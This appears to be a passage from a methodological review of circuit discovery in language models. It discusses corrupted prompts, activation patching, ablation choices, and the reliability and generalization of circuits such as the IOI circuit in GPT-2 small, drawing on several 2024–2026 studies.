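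*MIB* shows that the last demand is separate from the choice of name. When Llama-3.1 8B had to choose between the two names, it was right almost every time. When it could produce any token, it gave the correct name only 69% of the time, while GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, did so 92% of the time. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names.

A multiple-choice question makes different demands. One *MIB* task states that a box is brown, asks for the colour of the box, and offers gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The model needs no outside knowledge, but it has to find the colour in the text, match it to an option, track that option's letter, and output the letter instead of the word "brown". Matching letters to options is a substantial demand. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all 50 test questions correctly with the labels A to D or 1 to 4, but only 52% with random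 letters such as E, Z, F and L.

The same change affects questions meant to test knowledge. On the easier grade-school science questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% to 26%, about the level of guessing, when the labels were random letters, although the questions and answers stayed the same. Llama-3.1 8B fell only from 93% to 86%, so how much a demand matters depends on the model. Bean and colleagues advise testing such subtasks on their own, so researchers can tell a lack of knowledge from trouble with the format.

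### One task, different demands on people and models

A list of the demands a task places on people may be wrong for a model. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 openly available models and compared the results with published human data. Their Stroop task replaced coloured ink with a written label for the colour, and the model had to name that colour and ignore the colour word.

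| | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict | Answered with the word itself when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

The models' poor results don't establish that they are bad at inhibition. A model could do badly because it misunderstood which label to report, without having anything like a habit to suppress. In the usual version, people see a colour and have to hold back a well-practised habit of reading. A model gets both the colour and the word as text, and has to read both, work out which one the instruction refers to, and report that one. The human test also normally measures speed, but the model doesn't have to respond quickly.

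Nobody gave the text version to people, so the gap combines a difference between people and models with a difference between two tasks. The gap was also much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, where conflict raised the error rate by 4 percentage points more than in people. The interval ran from −3 to 14, so these models may not differ from people. The study did not include closed models.

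Hou and colleagues' results also bear on Freiesleben's plan to start from human theories. Across models, Stroop scores correlated 0.44 with scores for repeating strings of digits, compared with 0.06 in a human sample. They also sorted the 13 tasks into five groups by their origins in psychology, such as working memory and cognitive control, and tested whether a model's scores on all but one task in a group helped predict its score on the remaining task. The improvement in prediction was small and uncertain, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. These were not the Cattell–Horn–Carroll groups, and the text versions changed the tasks, but the result is still a reason to test a human network on models before relying on it. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ from the human one.

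### Corrupted prompts as subtraction

Researchers cannot write a prompt that requires only one process, so they compare two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Patching in activations from the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian translation as the corrupted prompt shows where the model represents the language. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" shows what determines which fact the model recalls. The clean prompt hardly changes across these comparisons, but each one identifies different components.

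This logic dates back to at least the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people as they repeated syllables. They took longer when they had to repeat whichever syllable they heard than when they had to repeat one particular syllable and ignore the others. Donders reasoned that both tasks involve hearing and recognising a syllable, so the extra time must be how long it takes to choose a response. Psychologists call this the subtraction method.

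Activation patching performs a similar subtraction on one component at a time. If a component has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, patching it changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero. The circuit can therefore omit components that are essential to the answer because both prompts require them in the same way, including those that do the general work on grammar that almost every task needs.

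Donders' method assumes that adding a process to a task leaves the others as they were. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion, and it was soon controversial, since someone who has to choose between responses may also listen differently. Language models give several reasons to doubt it too:

- The IOI circuit has backup heads that take over when the name movers stop working, so removing one process changes another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost effect.
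- Effects do not add up. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one head alone has no effect, corrupting the other alone has no effect, and corrupting both destroys the answer. The two separate results add up to zero although the heads do all the work.
- A longer prompt can change what existing components do. When Wang and colleagues added the sentence about Mary's good day, the S-inhibition heads began to attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They had not done anything comparable on the original prompts or on the corrupted ones.

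Donders could measure only the total time, but researchers studying a model can partly check the assumption by comparing what the other components do in the two runs. They can also patch in both directions. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which components are necessary for the answer, and putting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. In the example of the two interchangeable heads, restoring either one brings back the answer, so patching in this second direction identifies both.

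### Two corruptions of one IOI prompt

A researcher might compare the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a version that replaces only the second "John" with "Bob". Both prompts have three names in the same places and need a name at the end, so the processes that recognise names and predict a noun largely cancel. Only the clean prompt repeats a name, so the heads that detect the repetition, and those that use it to steer attention away from "John", remain in the circuit. The name movers also remain, because only the repetition of "John" gives them a basis for favouring "Mary".

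If the researcher keeps the pattern but changes the names, as in "When Max and Fred went to the store, Max gave a drink to", the prompt still has a repeated name in the same position. Heads that encode the repetition and its position produce almost the same output in both runs, so their contributions cancel when the runs are compared. The name movers' contributions remain because these heads copy "Fred" in one run and "Mary" in the other.

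| Process | Corrupted prompt: John, Mary, Bob | Corrupted prompt: Max, Fred, Max |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a noun after "to" | Largely cancels | Cancels |
| Recognising names | Largely cancels | Cancels |
| Detecting the repetition | Remains | Cancels |
| Tracking the position of the repeated name | Remains | Cancels |
| Representing which names are present | Remains only for the last name | Remains |
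| Copying the chosen name | Remains | Remains |

Wang and colleagues' measurements support this analysis. They patched the duplicate token and induction heads, which signal the repetition, and compared the damage with that from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching with prompts that changed the position of the repeated name's first mention caused at least 88% as much damage. Patching with prompts that changed the name but kept its position caused less than 8% as much. A researcher who used only the second kind of prompt would have concluded that the duplicate token and induction heads hardly matter.

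Studies that appear to use the same corruption can also subtract different things. Wang and colleagues replace all the names in their three-name prompts, which changes both the repetition and the identities of the first two people. *MIB* replaces only the repeated name, as do Wu and Barez. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to find what a component does and wide changes to check that a circuit includes everything relevant.

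Replacing "John" with "Bob" removes the repetition, but it also introduces a third person and leaves two plausible recipients, making the sentence ambiguous when the clean prompt was not. It also changes who gives the drink, so any heads that track grammatical role could remain in the circuit alongside those that detect repetition.

The choice of corruption sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and fill in a missing one by finding another copy of the same segment elsewhere in the protein. The researchers disrupted the copy in four ways, including substituting similar amino acids, shuffling the segment and masking it out. The resulting circuits differed in size, but the smallest, from substituting similar amino acids, was largely contained in the others. Circuits found with one corruption also worked well under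 another. All four corruptions removed the matching copy, whereas the two IOI corruptions remove different things, so there is less reason to expect them to yield the same circuit.

### How *MIB* designs its comparisons

*MIB* gives every prompt a fixed set of corrupted versions, called counterfactual inputs, because the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". Each IOI prompt has eight, made by changing the names, swapping the first two, changing who gives the object, or combining these changes. The benchmark compares circuit-finding methods using the version with a third name. An addition prompt such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is" has seven. Some change only the ones digit or the tens digit of one number, and others change whether a digit carries. Most of the benchmark's experiments instead use two entirely new numbers, a broader comparison that cannot separate carrying from the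 rest of the addition.

Fixing the counterfactuals makes methods comparable, since no one can improve a result by choosing an easier contrast. It also means that the leaderboard ranks methods by how well they recover one particular difference. *MIB* has two scores for this, both based on the faithfulness $f$ of circuits $C_k$ that contain a fraction $k$ of the model's connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

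A circuit gets a high CPR when it performs the task well, so CPR suits a claim about what helps the model succeed. It gets a low CMD when it behaves like the full model, including the components that work against the right answer, so CMD suits a claim about the algorithm the model uses.

The design is less convincing for multiple-choice questions. Wu and Barez argue that when the corrupted prompt changes only the labels, such as from letters to numbers, the circuit mainly contains connections that match labels rather than connections that relate the question to the answers. This criticism seems right for the ARC science questions. All four ARC counterfactuals keep the question and change the labels or the order of the options, because the questions have no common template where a word could be swapped. The model needs the same scientific fact in both prompts, so the process that recalls it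 should largely cancel out when the prompts are compared, leaving better evidence about how the model reports an answer than about how it knows one.

Wu and Barez instead replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged. This preserves the work of relating the question to the options, but a model may favour an option without having seen the question. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's probability for the correct option exceeded the average for the wrong ones by 0.17. With the question removed, the margin rose to 0.39. Subtracting that baseline makes the measured contribution of reading the question negative. Researchers should therefore check how a model behaves on the corrupted prompts before they look for a circuit.

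Software can catch some mistakes of this kind. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit research, separates corruptions that change the answer, which are used to find circuits, from corruptions that preserve it, which are used to test whether a circuit survives a superficial change. It warns users who try to find a circuit with a paraphrase. This is a sensible default, though a pair of prompts with the same answer can still be informative. Swapping the first two names in an IOI prompt changes the answer's position but not the answer itself, and Wang and colleagues needed such prompts to isolate the position signal.

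### Removing everything except the target skill

A single corrupted prompt leaves many processes in the circuit. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove more of them by using two corrupted prompts. They studied GPT-2 small on three skills: using information from the previous token, induction (continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text), and in-context learning (following the pattern of examples in a prompt).

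Consider a text that mentions "a question" and later ends in "a". The model may predict "question" by induction. It may also do so because other parts of the text suggest it, which Chen and colleagues call a background effect, or because "question" often follows "a" in general, which they call a self effect. They wrote a corrupted text for each of these two effects and extracted circuits from all three versions. They then looked for paths, meaning chains of components through the layers, and scored each path by

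$$\text{Eff}_{\text{skill}} = \frac{\text{samples with the path in the original circuit and in neither corrupted one}}{\text{all samples}}$$

Paths that scored above a threshold became the skill's paths. The results looked more orderly than circuits found with a standard discovery method. Induction needs the previous-token skill, but with the standard method only 19% of the connections for induction also belonged to the previous-token circuit, compared with 74% with the new procedure. Chen and colleagues also included a task of comparing years, which should need the previous-token skill but not induction. Its paths shared 68% of their connections with the previous-token skill and 13% with induction.

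The procedure still assumes pure insertion. It discards any path that also appears in a corrupted text's circuit, even if the target skill needs that path. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining paths cannot reproduce the model's output on their own, so the usual faithfulness test does not apply.

They tested the paths by removing them instead. On induction samples, accuracy fell from 100% to 8% without the previous-token paths, and to zero without the induction paths. But removing the paths for any one skill reduced accuracy to 8% or less on the samples for every skill. Removing 500 random paths left it between 18% and 30%, so the selected paths are clearly important to the model. Chen and colleagues believe that the complex skills contain the simpler ones, which could explain why they all fail together, but the same would happen if the paths were simply necessary for predicting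 text. To distinguish these explanations, the test would need a skill that should survive the removal, and none of its six sets of samples provides one.

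## Checking that the circuit is sound and can be found again

Even with a well-chosen pair of prompts, the extracted circuit is only an estimate, because it also depends on which examples the researchers used, how they ablated the rest of the model, and the order in which their software tested the components. Psychologists check a test's reliability before its validity, because scores that change from week to week cannot be a good measure of anything. Likewise, researchers cannot yet call a circuit a mechanism if it changes with each extraction. Reliability is not enough, though, because a reliable measure can still be impure, as the stop-signal task showed.

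What has to stay the same depends on the claim. A template claim names particular components, so repeated searches should find the same ones. An algorithm claim can still hold if the components change, as long as the new ones carry out the same steps.

### Three tests of six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the usual faithfulness score with statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. They treated a circuit as a set of edges, the connections along which one component reads another's output, and tested for three properties:

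1. Preserved behaviour: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts and lower on the other half.
2. Localization: after the circuit has been removed, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
3. Minimality: removing any edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

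Two of the six circuits came from Tracr, a tool that turns a program into the weights of a small network, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models.

| Circuit | Task | Preserved behaviour | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (reversal) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr (proportion) | Work out what share of the tokens are "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
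| Induction | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Choose between "Mary" and "John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, failed every test. The first test is very strict because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the researchers detected no problem, and they did not measure how often the tests miss one.

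Both GPT-2 circuits did much better against random circuits, and were more faithful than at least nine in ten of those that contained 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without making either less faithful.

### The score depends on the ablation

Also in 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on the ablation method. For example, Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that replacing every activation gives the model's normal response to the corrupted prompt, while replacing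 only the circuit's activations mixes two runs in a way the model would never produce by itself.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the ablation can change which circuit scores highest, as well as shift all scores up or down, so the scores may not identify the best circuit. They made variants of published circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of them, keeping the size fixed. They scored each variant's faithfulness by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the full model's. On new prompts, they checked how often it gave the same answer as the model or, for Greater-Than, a valid year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

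| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (predicting its letters) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When ablation set activations to zero, choosing the more faithful of two Greater-Than circuits was slightly worse than chance. The first column has an advantage because the check on new prompts also used activations from other prompts, but it still contains errors. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, the same kind of ablation misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, although the wrong choice usually lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

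Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the circuits' surroundings. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the remaining components, and unusual inputs disrupt some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the experiment shows that the surroundings can determine the ranking but does not provide a better score. Restored activations may also give a circuit information that it could not have computed.

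### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only the frequency of the words. A model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. In a shorter version, the model should continue "river table seven cloud river table" with "seven". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency.

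The study used five openly available Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It found the circuits with ACDC, a program that goes through a model's edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Three runs in each condition, each with new prompts, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to show that rare words have a mechanism of their own. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. Circuits from the same band also shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found on rare words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones.

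However, the differences between bands were about as large as those between repeated runs on a single band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band. The circuits from those runs still worked equally well on one another's prompts.

| Model | Edges of a circuit that appear in all five conditions | Accuracy of the edges common to all conditions, relative to the full circuit | Accuracy on another run's prompts, relative to its own |
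|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 99% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 100% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 100% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 102% |

The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to do the task well, especially in the largest model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues included every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, this larger core recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. It also contained nearly all of the familiar copying mechanism, in which previous token heads pass information to induction heads. The models reached their predictions in later layers when the words were rare, but they seem to have used the same mechanism.

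The researchers also added each band's own edges to the strict core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the others, so the edges were useful for words of any frequency. The researchers describe these edges as unique to one band, but the increase is as large as the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that other bands share some of the added edges, which would make the improvement on those bands less surprising.

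Another test copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. In most of the models, the transplant was near the final layer, after much of the computation that finds the answer, so the test gives less information about the earlier steps.

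Circuit studies often keep whole nodes (heads or MLP blocks) running, including connections that the discovery method had removed, which can make a circuit look far better than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues found accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only the edges of the strict core, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the same nodes. The difference reached 0.85 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where an almost useless set of edges appeared to be a nearly complete circuit.

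The study covers one artificial task and one family of models, and it lacks a positive control, meaning a case where two mechanisms differ. The researchers tried to create one by having the models copy the word before a repeated sequence instead of the word after it, but the models scored 0%. The tests may therefore be poor at detecting a separate mechanism.

### Why different circuits can do the same work

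When either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer, ACDC discards the one it tests first, because removing it changes almost nothing, and then keeps the other. Testing them in the opposite order would produce a different circuit, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the order matters by changing only the order in which ACDC went through the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. About half of the edges in a typical circuit therefore depended on how the heads within a layer were ordered, which is arbitrary.

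Circuits also vary for reasons other than redundancy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and found that it varied considerably with the prompts, even between paraphrases. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem would remain even with unlimited data. They trained tiny networks on logical functions and listed every possible circuit, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations.

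Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 by searching for a circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that chose the right name every time when everything else was set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Twenty such searches produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

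The two studies used different criteria, so this result does not necessarily contradict the large shared core in the Pythia models. Chen and colleagues' common set excludes any edge missing from even one of 20 circuits, while the Pythia core includes edges found in at least three of five conditions. They also optimized their circuits to choose the right name, whereas the Pythia study used ACDC to find circuits that preserved the model's full set of predicted probabilities. Preserving all the probabilities is a stricter goal, so fewer circuits can meet it. When Chen and colleagues used another discovery method with each goal, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when the goal was to match all the probabilities, but by only 6% when it was to choose the right name.

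Chen and colleagues conclude that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the circuits exist. Removing the first of the two circuits reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The 96 edges that the circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

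### Circuits that the model may not use

Chen and colleagues' smallest IOI circuit has three edges and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and makes "Mary" less likely. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends equally to every position. It would then suppress "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the head produces the correct answer in the circuit even though it works against that answer in the full model.

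Even in models designed to be easy to interpret, researchers can find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, and found small, readable circuits by pruning, which searches for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task. In a weight-sparse model that learned to continue "when Leo ran home," with "he", pruning can also find about 30 nodes that output "is" after male names and "when" after female names, with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task takes about 10 nodes.

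Some of the readable circuits also work differently from the model. In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name when it chooses between "he" and "she". In the pruned circuit, that head attends equally to every word, which gives the right answer only because the remaining nodes respond to names and almost nothing else. Pruning also changes what some other nodes respond to. One node responds to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned circuit.

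Testing on new prompts can reveal that a pruned circuit behaves differently from the full model. In a simplified IOI task, the model has to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people, and pruning used only prompts where the two were of opposite gender. A circuit can solve these prompts by using either person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong because they used the second person's gender and chose the opposite pronoun. Pruning runs that differed only in their random starting points produced both kinds of circuit.

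### Ties, baselines and the unit of comparison

Even for the same two circuits, the overlap depends on how researchers measure it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared the circuits in an ordinary model and a weight-sparse one. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.67, which looks like good evidence of a shared mechanism.

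Many heads had the same score, however, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order. Both lists therefore tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, slightly more than expected by chance.

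A high overlap can also be only slightly above chance. Repeated extractions from a single model gave groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but for the weight-sparse model, random selections of the same size scored 0.75–0.77. However, the order by size of the circuits from three versions of the training stayed the same when the researchers repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. Sheng and Fu recommend that every study report its extraction rule and threshold, how it breaks ties, the unit of comparison and a random baseline.

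### Repeating, voting and certifying

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times, or at least five for models above a billion parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs. In their study, this voting raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But it takes a lot of computing time. The study's 75 circuits took about 736 hours on GPUs, even though its largest model was very small by present standards.

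Voting can fail when a model contains several interchangeable routes. If five edges can each do the same job and every run keeps a different one, none wins a majority, and the final circuit omits all five even though one of them is necessary. Researchers should therefore test the accuracy of the final circuit as well as that of the circuits from individual runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend transfer tests, in which researchers run each circuit on the other condition's prompts before interpreting a difference in structure. In the Pythia study, the circuits for rare and common words differed in structure, and transfer tests kept the researchers from interpreting this as a difference in mechanism. Good transfer shows that two circuits are interchangeable on those prompts, but not whether they work the same way, because they can give the same answers for different reasons.

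Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned voting into a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes examples from the dataset at random, runs any discovery method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, rejects it if more than $\tau$ exclude it, and otherwise abstains, which also leaves the component out. The decisions that it does make hold for any dataset that differs from the original by at most

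$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples, where $p$ is the probability of deleting each example. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9%, because the method estimates the votes from a sample.

The formula follows from requiring a component to keep its majority. Suppose that $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the default settings for image models, and that someone replaces one example. The method deletes that example in 60% of the runs, so the change can affect at most the other 40%, and a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%. With two replacements, the method deletes both in only 36% of the runs, and the majority is no longer guaranteed. These settings guarantee stability against a single change. With larger datasets and other settings, Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes.

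In GPT-2 small, certification reduced the IOI circuit from 30% of the model's edges to 13% and the Greater-Than circuit from 4% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy. On a harder version of IOI with prompts unlike those used to find the circuit, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Many of the edges in the uncertified circuits were therefore unnecessary, and some reduced accuracy on the harder prompts.

The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset, not whether the circuit is the one the model uses or whether it is labeled correctly. Every IOI prompt repeats the subject's name, so the prompts in any random sample do too. A circuit that only detects repetition could therefore be certified as easily as one that identifies the recipient.

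## Testing the circuit on new wordings, languages and the model's own errors

Most of the checks so far used prompts from the templates that produced the circuit. A capability claim also needs prompts that are worded differently but require the same ability. If a model answers those correctly too, there are three ways it might do so:

1. The same components do the same work.
2. The same components do different work, for example because they respond to different information.
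3. Different components do the work.

In the second case, researchers have found the right heads but described a procedure that holds only for the original wording. In the third, the circuit explains little beyond the template. Which outcome researchers report depends partly on whether they compare heads, connections or the information those connections carry.

### A circuit that does better than its model

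*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on two kinds of prompt on which it should fail. DoubleIO prompts repeat the recipient's name by adding "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench." If the circuit removes every repeated name, it has no name left to choose. If it removes the most frequent name, it should answer "John" on TripleIO prompts.

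Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts, but only on the full model. Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit, on 200 prompts of each kind. They calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
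| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention, but the circuit's stays strong. A circuit that explained the model well would also get worse at the task.

Nainani and colleagues write that the model predicts "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. This figure seems to be the average logit difference of 2.118 converted into a probability, since $1/(1+e^{-2.118}) \approx 0.89$, rather than the share of prompts the model gets right. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, that share was about three quarters.

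### How the ablation gives away the answer

The circuit succeeds because of how researchers test it. The published circuit specifies where in the prompt each head belongs to it, as well as which heads it contains. The duplicate token and induction heads belong to it only at the second "John", because that is where they mattered on the original prompts. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect:

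1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads respond to both repetitions, "John" and "Mary".
2. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. This erases what the duplicate token heads produce at the second "Mary".
3. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal that "John" is a repeated name, but no such signal about "Mary".
4. They turn the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

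Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the subject's second mention. The experimenter must know which person is the subject to decide which repetition to keep, so the setup already contains the information the circuit is supposed to work out. The problem could not appear on the original prompts because they repeat only one name.

The heads' attention fits this account. In the full model, head 6 in layer 8, one of the S-inhibition heads, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much. One duplicate token head and two induction heads shift in the same direction. Two other S-inhibition heads strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why GPT-2 small still gets most of these prompts right.

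### What generalized and what did not

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. For DoubleIO, they restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which added 10 edges to the original 110. For TripleIO, they added 20. Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads, and the original edges make up 92% of the edges in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% in the TripleIO circuit. They conclude that the IOI circuit "generalizes surprisingly well".

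Some of the edge overlap is guaranteed, because each new circuit consists of the old one plus some extra edges. There is better evidence that the model reuses the heads. When the researchers used the new prompts to measure the effect of every head in the model, the original name movers and S-inhibition heads still had the largest effects.

The new circuits also match the model only partly. On DoubleIO prompts, the original circuit's logit difference was 0.60 above the model's, and the new circuit's was 0.50 below it. The gap shrank much more on TripleIO prompts, from 1.95 to 0.25. So the list of heads carries over to the new prompts, but the published circuit does not match the model on them, and the three-step procedure does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

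That choice seems to depend partly on the order of the names. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when "Mary" comes first in the prompt. Head 2 in layer 2, a previous token head, mostly responds to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which repetition to suppress, but leave a fuller explanation to later work. If they are right, the model is using word order here rather than who is giving the drink.

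Larger models handle such prompts much better. When Rai and colleagues added a sentence about the recipient, GPT-2 small's accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 99.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 100% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing repeated names cannot explain the larger models' scores, so the three steps are a poor guide to how those models do the task.

### Circuits for individual prompts

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it works out why the head attends to a particular token:

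1. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components.
2. It splits each contribution further, along the directions that the head uses to compute attention.
3. It removes these pieces, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold.

The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention. The method then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

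How much a prompt's wording affects the circuit can depend on the model. Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the prompts by how many connections and directions their circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and wording made little further difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

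Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already pointed out that earlier work on IOI did not distinguish between the two name orders. They compared the circuits for a prompt and its name-swapped version and reported subtle differences.

In GPT-2 small, many of the signals are the same whether the recipient is named first or second, but head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, receives very different ones in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head adds a matching signal at "to", and the match leads the name mover to attend to "Kelly". When the recipient is named first, that name cannot be the second item, and the name mover relies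 on more general cues about sentence structure.

This is the second of the three outcomes, because the same head finds the recipient in different ways. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the circuit depends more on a name's position than on which name it is.

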